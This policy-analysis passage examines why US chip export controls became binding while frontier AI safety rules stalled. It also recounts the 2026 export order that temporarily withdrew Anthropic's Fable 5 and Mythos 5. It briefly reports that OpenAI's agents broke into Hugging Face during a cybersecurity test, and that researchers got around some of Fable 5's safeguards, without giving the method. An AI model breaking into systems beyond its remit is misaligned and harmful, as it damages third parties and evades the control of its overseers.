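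Supporters of AI safety rules have also described a threat to survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 statement, signed by many leading experts, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The theory does not require an enemy, so this appeal could have worked. But nobody can be blamed for an accident before it happens, and a rule against misuse has to cover everyone because nobody knows who the attacker will be. Safety rules also restrict American companies, which many politicians see as the country's champions against China.

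Much of the public seems to accept the threat from AI anyway. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from late September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, which suggests that people find it easier to fear a human culprit.

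### What voters want, and whether they vote on it

Large majorities of Americans favour AI rules in polls with quite different wording. The table includes the Quinnipiac poll and two Fox News polls, reported by Balara (2025) and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. It also includes an AP-NORC poll from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) and a poll from *New Polling* by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group.

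| Poll | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
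| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Americans nationally | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |
| AIPI | Voters in toss-up House districts | Guardrails on AI, or no regulation? | 81% guardrails, 8% no regulation |

The December 2025 question is the most useful here because it gives China as the reason to go faster. Four in five voters still chose caution. Men, Republicans and people over 65 were more willing to go faster, but Balara reports majorities for caution in every group. The wording may have favored caution, since "careful" sounds better than "rapid" to most people. AIPI's question made the cautious answer even easier to choose, because few people want no regulation at all.

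Voters in political battlegrounds also strongly favoured two more specific proposals, a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. But Fox found voters divided on who should do the regulating.

Whether these views decide elections is much less clear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but respondents could say so without giving up anything else. The same poll asked which party would handle each of seven issues better. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats, 29% chose the Republicans, and 16% had no opinion, compared with no more than 6% on any of the other six issues. The AP-NORC poll likewise found little confidence in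 either party's ability to manage AI. A member of Congress may therefore lose very few voters by ignoring the issue, even if doing so disappoints most of them.

Voters did not demand the 2022 chip controls either. Hostility to China probably helped mainly by making the controls awkward to oppose in public. Even Nvidia argued that selling chips would help America win, not that China was harmless. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America exaggerates in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* by saying, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Nvidia beat the GAIN AI Act, and the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate, though both bills were about China.

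### The race as an argument against safety rules

A country can extend its lead in a race by speeding up or by slowing its rival. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Someone who cares only about the size of the US lead can therefore consistently support chip controls, which slow China, and oppose safety rules, which on this view slow the United States.

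Technology companies were arguing that restricting them would help China before anyone proposed frontier safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. In its 2025 AI policy suggestions to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

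Politicians in both parties repeated the argument. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats more often said that good guardrails would help America lead, but they also accepted that it had to lead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds the same assumption in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Although the argument against rules supposed that China would not regulate AI, one speaker at the hearings warned senators against adopting regulations that China already had.

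On 21 May 2026, Trump called off an AI order hours before he was due to sign it, citing the race with China. He told reporters he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The order would only have set up a voluntary framework for the government to see models before release. The race may not have been his only reason, since Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several chief executives could not make the ceremony. The argument was enough to delay a voluntary measure, but Trump signed an order with a voluntary review 12 days later.

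How far a safety rule would set the United States back in a race with China depends on the rule. A 30-day review shortens the lead at release by at most a month, and by less if developers keep working on the next model during the review. A law that stopped companies from using AI to automate their research could reduce the lead far more. Abiri argues that the lead is not worth giving up safety rules for, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But the same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since a delay of a month or two is more likely to let China overtake if the gap is that small.

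China already reviews AI models before release. Every AI service open to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). More than 700 generative models had registered by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that a fast-moving AI industry can operate under such a review.

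It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers face the kind of safety rules proposed in Washington. The Chinese rules require adherence to "core socialist values", and much of the review concerns what a model may say. They cover services offered to the public, so a developer could apparently use a dangerous model internally without registering it. Abiri also notes that Beijing dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final 2023 rules, apparently to help its AI companies, which suggests that the Chinese government also worries about losing the race.

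Others doubt that China is in the race that Americans describe. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country sprinting towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, would not have discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and refusing American chips could help China win a longer race by forcing Chinese firms to make their own. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear to be racing but might start if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

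At least one prominent developer has moved toward supporting binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. In June 2026 he endorsed mandatory tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position, which seems too strong, since the company had cautiously supported SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei could also hold both views consistently, because requiring tests before release is different from pausing development.

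### The same rival as a reason to sell chips

Chip controls loosened in 2025 even though China was still a named adversary, so having one was not enough to keep them strict. In Pew's survey that March, the share of respondents with an unfavourable view of China was only four percentage points lower than a year earlier, and members of Congress from both parties objected to the chip sales. Trump also kept talking about the rivalry, and was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

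The idea of winning had changed. According to Transformer, important Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could gain lasting dominance. On that view, every chip that reaches China is a risk. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes chips as well as models. By that definition, selling chips to China is a way to win. American technology companies also had a commercial interest in selling to China. Phenomenal World argues that they had reached the limit of the profits they could make under the controls.

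Bradford and colleagues think threats and power explain fairly well why the United States and China compete over technology, but give limited insight into which tools each will use or why a government sometimes holds back. This case fits that view, though the rivalry may still have limited what Trump could sell, since he kept Blackwell chips out of China.

### The same advocates, with different results

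Some of the same people and funders supported both chip controls and AI safety rules, so the two policies can be compared while holding the advocates roughly constant. Besides Tarun Chhabra, the people behind the 2022 controls included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, according to a WIRED report cited by Transformer. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI and helped write the 2023 order that required reports from developers.

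Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where these officials had worked, and the research organisation RAND. It also funded a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation had also given money to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

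For people worried about catastrophic risk, chip controls and safety rules complement each other. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down for safety when it mattered. If chip controls added six months to the lead and safety tests used up two, the country could have both and still be four months further ahead than with neither. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether very powerful AI would follow human aims. The argument also assumes that China would not respond as it fell behind.

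These advocates got licensing rules backed by criminal penalties for chips, but for AI models they got only a reporting duty that lasted about a year and a Californian bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed. They brought much the same money and skill to both efforts, so those cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not prove that China does, because the chip controls also needed no vote, whereas SB 1047 had to get past a legislature and a governor.

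Having China as a named adversary helps explain why chip controls also won support from people who weren't worried about superintelligence. A senator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still vote for the controls out of concern about Chinese missiles and spying. A similar reason to support safety tests is harder to find, although fear of hackers and biological weapons may provide one.

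Nvidia tried to break up this coalition by calling supporters of the GAIN AI Act "doomers". The label drew on the links between AI safety groups and effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible and has put much of its money into work on AI risk. Those links partly explain where the controls came from, but they have no bearing on whether the chips would help the Chinese military. Nvidia also had an obvious interest in the answer to that question, with perhaps $50 billion of Chinese sales at stake over the next year.

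Senator Jim Banks replied that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from enemies who would use them against the country. He could make that argument without believing anything about superintelligence. If doomers had as much influence in Washington as Nvidia suggested, they should also have won binding safety rules, which they wanted at least as much as export controls.

### A break-in with no foreign enemy

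In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. No foreign government or human hacker ordered the attack. If politicians needed an enemy before they would act, the break-in should have had little effect.

The break-in had a noticeable effect. It helped prompt the Homeland Security "kill switch" bill that same month. By September, senators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and six companies had signed the White House safety accord. The break-in doesn't fully explain these developments, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft law in June and Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in April. It probably added urgency to work that had already begun.

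The incident's effect on public opinion is harder to show. Support for rules was already high in the Fox polls of December and May. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that Americans' views of AI had already become more negative. In late September, after more warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac called little changed since March. That question is only a rough guide to support for safety rules, since someone can find AI useful at work and still want the government to test it. But the result suggests that the incident influenced politicians more than voters.

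Congress moved faster after November's Nvidia scandal, which involved a suspected Chinese spy, than after the break-in at Hugging Face. Within weeks of the scandal, Talking Points Memo reported that tighter chip controls might have a veto-proof majority. The break-in had led to no binding federal rule in more than four months. This was partly because the chip bills were already further along, but the suspected spy also made it harder for Republicans to side with Nvidia.

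The administration's measures in 2026 also went further when officials could imagine a foreign attacker. Mythos could have helped hostile hackers, and the June order that followed gave national security agencies a role in checking models for hacking abilities. But after the break-in by OpenAI's own agents, Trump asked the companies to police themselves.

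## Are chips simply easier to write rules for than AI models?

Chips are easier to write rules for, mainly because a regulator can calculate how powerful a chip is, while there is no agreed way to calculate how safe a model is. But AI laws also use numbers to define which companies they cover, and several rules with easily measured criteria still failed, so ease of measurement explains the form of the rules better than it explains which ones took effect.

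### What makes a chip easy to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed statement of this explanation. It listed four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they hold thousands of specialised chips and use a lot of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. At the time, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data centre graphics chips, and TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, relying on machines that only ASML makes.

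A trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Sastry and colleagues rated trained models low on how easily governments can detect and measure them, but as high as chips on concentration, because few organisations work at the frontier. A regulator of frontier models would therefore also have few companies to watch, so concentration does little to explain why chip controls became binding while AI safety rules stalled.

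### The arithmetic of a chip limit

BIS's main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the result is about the same for both. The main version of Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, which is above the limit of 4,800.

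The definition has to specify how to count operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chipmakers do. It excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Nvidia includes that extra speed when it advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, and counting it would double the chip's score.

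The table applies the formula to the makers' published figures for the main server version of each chip.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
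| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 896 | 6,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed a chip under its new control only if the chip scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia kept the H800 outside the control by matching the H100's processing speed but cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, from 900 in the main version of the H100. The Congressional Research Service gives the original link speed as 600, which is the A100's figure. BIS concluded a year after the rule that some chips outside the control were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside it.

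The 2023 rule dropped the link speed test and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one powerful chip with several small ones. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia had split it into four equal chips, each would have scored about 3,950, below the main limit. But each would still have had a density of about 19, and the rule also covers any chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

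BIS added a lower tier for weaker data centre chips, whose sellers had to notify it before shipping them to China or else get a licence. A chip could fall into this tier with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it was 32 points below the first score threshold and about 0.3 below the second density threshold.

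BIS's formula did not count the H20's fast memory, which matters for running a trained model because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory. Officials therefore had to act outside the published limits, apparently by letter, when they stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

The January 2026 rule does count memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X is so close to the score limit that BIS probably chose the number with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 and exceeds both limits. The independent laboratory that tests a sample of the chips can check both figures.

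### AI laws have numbers too

SB 53, SB 1047, BIS's 2024 reporting proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights all set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. A regulator can relate that number directly to a chip's speed. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would take just under four months to reach it. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, they would take nearly ten months.

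Deciding which companies a safety law covers is not the main obstacle. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for counting training computation are not fully standardised, and a regulator may have to rely on the developer's own records. But a developer generally knows roughly how much computation it has used, and SB 53's revenue threshold is even easier to check.

The training threshold is a crude guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, and a small, specialised model might be dangerous too, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. The chip limit is similarly crude, since a chip's score does not show whether its buyer will use it for hypersonic missiles or online shopping.

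### What would a safe model have to achieve?

Deciding what a covered company must achieve is harder. SB 53 defines a catastrophe in numbers but does not set an acceptable chance of one. A legislature could set a figure, but nobody would know how to check whether a company met it.

A chip's maximum speed does not depend on who is using it or how hard they try, but the result of a model safety test does. If testers ask a model 1,000 times to help with a dangerous task and it fails every time, then by the usual standard of 95% confidence it could still succeed in up to 0.3% of attempts, or about 3,000 in a million. This assumes the testers were as skilled and persistent as a real attacker. The result may also stop applying if someone changes the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that a small amount of further training can make a model less safe.

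This helps explain why SB 53 requires disclosure but sets no level of safety. Each company writes its own framework, so the state does not have to decide how safe a model must be.

But a rule doesn't need a numerical threshold. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk", and California's legislature passed it. Courts regularly decide whether a doctor or carmaker took reasonable care, and drug regulators weigh risks against benefits without a single score for safety. Companies can fairly object that a vague standard is less predictable, but a legislature can still enact one.

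BIS had a similar problem with chips. It wanted to keep American technology from strengthening the Chinese military. In 2022 it wrote that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made it harder to tell what an item was for. It therefore controlled chips by performance and adopted a presumption against most sales to China, including those to harmless buyers.

Congress could write an equally simple rule for models by requiring a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and telling the regulator to refuse most applications. That threshold would be easy to measure, but the rule would keep most new frontier models from American customers, so it would have very little support. Chips seem easier to write rules for partly because the US is more willing to block harmless sales to China than harmless products at home.

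### Chip rules also need repair

The government has long been revising its measures of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the formula used to control whole computers, after an agreement among countries that coordinate their export controls. Exporters later told BIS that they could do the 2022 chip rule's calculation in several ways. BIS agreed that its instructions were inadequate and rewrote them in 2023. Six months later it had to correct and clarify the new version in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese memory maker ChangXin reportedly recalculated its chips' features to bring them below the 2022 limits.

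Some parts of the chip rules do not depend on physical measurements. The 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which depends partly on how the company sells them. Under the January 2026 rule, if a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees. This condition of the chip licence concerns models, and laboratory tests of the chips cannot verify it.

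Remote use of chips in foreign data centres is the largest gap in the chip controls. Sastry and colleagues are right that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, but the owner of a data centre has little reason to turn away a paying customer unless the law requires it. BIS asked for comments on the problem in its 2023 rule, about three years before it closed part of the gap. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that Chinese companies might illegally use American cloud services to get computing power.

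Officials can count chips but don't necessarily know where they are, as the purchases from TSMC by a shell company working with Huawei showed. A crate of chips is much easier to hide than a large data centre, which may be easy to detect.

### Easy to measure, but dropped anyway

BIS's 2024 reporting proposal used numerical thresholds and didn't require anyone to define a safe model, but BIS never finalized it. This suggests that ease of measurement did not decide which rules succeeded.

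The AI Diffusion Rule is a stronger counterexample because BIS had already issued it. Its caps on computing power used the same kind of arithmetic as the China controls, and its control on model weights had a clear threshold, but the Trump administration abandoned both. SB 53, by contrast, became law without a metric for safety.

Ease of measurement also cannot explain why BIS loosened the chip controls. The H200 was as easy to measure when BIS presumptively denied licences to sell it to China as when it began considering them case by case. A limit of 21,000 is no easier to check than one of 4,800, and the choice between them depends on what the president wants to sell.

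Being able to measure chips probably helped BIS write the 2022 rule quickly, and it left Nvidia little room to dispute whether a particular chip was covered. The lack of an agreed safety test for AI models has mattered most where legislators were already willing to act. It pushed California towards disclosure, and it may be one reason the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without first setting a binding standard for what counts as dangerous.

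## What happened when export law was used on an AI company's models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the same tool it had used in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Within five hours Anthropic had switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. The episode is close to an experiment because the legal tool stayed the same while the target changed from a chip to a model, and export law worked just as fast on the model. But the order lasted only 18 days, and other developers could not tell from it what they had to do to avoid one.

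### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

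Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

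Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Gizmodo reported that a group of cybersecurity experts also supported the company in an open letter.

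Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement also covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick gave no specific reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties.

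The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it cut off Americans too. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

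The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic says government testers examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government stopped the model, and found both extraordinarily strong.

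The table compares this order with the government's April 2025 notice to Nvidia about the H20.

| | Nvidia's H20 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could not get the product without a licence | Customers in China | Foreigners anywhere, including the United States |
| Effect on American customers | Little or none | They lost access too |
| How long the stop lasted | About four months | 18 days, with some access to Mythos 5 after 14 |
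| What the company offered | 15% of the proceeds | A new safeguard and closer cooperation on testing |

### The two provisions behind the letter

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 1758(b)(1) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS had avoided section 1758 for chipmaking equipment in 2022 because it required public comment first, but the department used it in 2026 without any public comment.

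The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of the item going to a "military-intelligence" user or use in China, Russia or a few other countries.

The order therefore depended on three claims: that the models were items covered by the EAR, that letting someone use them counted as an export, and that the risk involved military intelligence in one of the listed countries. Each claim is open to dispute.

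The regulations cover "technology", which broadly means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no such item. A trained model's weights fit that definition more easily, but the administration had disowned the AI Diffusion Rule's control on them a year earlier.

### Is using a model an export?

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on those computers. If a Canadian programmer does this from Toronto, it is not obvious that anything controlled has left the United States, except possibly the answer.

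Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's authority is plausible but depends on what the order controls. The government's case is strongest for the model's weights, though controlling them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw. The government could also argue that certain answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

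Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. When a foreigner uses a model inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or code.

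The government could reply that people can copy a model without seeing inside it. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The EAR's deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. This is a good argument, but distillation may be a more practical threat than reverse engineering. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers copy its models this way.

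The government's biggest problem is probably BIS's own record. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacks the power to license remote access under existing law, since the bill's supporters in the House apparently thought a new law was needed. But the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, and a bill that has passed one chamber cannot take away a power that an earlier statute gave. In November 2026, BIS addressed Chinese companies' remote use of chips by requiring licences to ship the chips to data centres. It may have had some doubts about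 controlling remote use directly.

Another statute might not have helped. The Harvard essay considers IEEPA, the emergency powers law, which reaches further than the EAR in some ways. The Treasury has used IEEPA to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the law does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers might count as those.

### Was China the reason?

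Military intelligence seems an odd reason for the letter to cite in a dispute over a flaw in a consumer product. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried him, and the rule covers military intelligence in only a few countries, which makes it a strange basis for denying Canadians access. Mayer Brown accepts that models with such hacking abilities could pose a real risk if foreign intelligence services used them, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

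The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Other reports named SK Telecom, a South Korean company with early access to Mythos and alleged ties to Beijing, according to *Anthropic* (heise online). Officials had reviewed a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos and considered export controls before the June release, according to a Washington Post report cited in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the flaw and the controls.

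If these reports are right, the order was closer to an ordinary export control than it first appeared. But concern about China would explain the order on Mythos 5 much better than the one on Fable 5, and the government could have dealt with one suspect partner by telling Anthropic to drop it. The public dispute did not centre on a foreign buyer, and the department lifted the controls after Anthropic changed a safeguard. So the government was probably concerned mainly about the flaw, and China was a reason to take it more seriously.

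### Nobody else had to agree

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. He explained that is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). An application to export a single controlled chip may therefore get more scrutiny from other departments than the decision to withdraw a model used by millions of people.

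Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but this letter also relied on section 4817, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick whether the department had met those requirements. They also asked what evidence had led to the decision, whether other models on sale had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

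At the hearing, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

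The courts did not settle the legal questions while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although it was already fighting the Defense Department in two courts. ECRA's limits on judicial review may have discouraged a lawsuit. The company also had commercial reasons to settle quickly, since it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier.

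### OpenAI gets a request

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

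OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them.

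Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government was approving models. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, according to webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", citing the June executive order, under which reviews are voluntary.

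OpenAI received no order and faced no stated penalty, so the request fails the first two tests of a binding rule. It still delayed a major product OpenAI would have preferred to release to everyone at once. OpenAI surely complied partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Kessler was fairly open about this in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. HSF Kramer also thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes it very risky to stay out of that process.

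Fear of an export order is only part of the explanation. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the letter to Anthropic. Altman later called the process "very productive", though he had good reason to be polite because his company had more models to release.

### Was Anthropic a special case?

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, so the episode may reveal more about that quarrel than about export law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August a federal judge called the Defense Department's supply chain risk label unlawful retaliation. An appeals court later upheld a parallel label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order and said it showed he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein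 adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Sacks denied any connection. His denial has some support, because OpenAI, which had no such history, also had to limit a powerful model. The quick settlement supports it too, since officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 off the market much longer. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order that took a product away from existing customers, even though it had also let the government test its model in advance. The difference might be due to Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the flaw or to the quarrel, and the public evidence does not show which.

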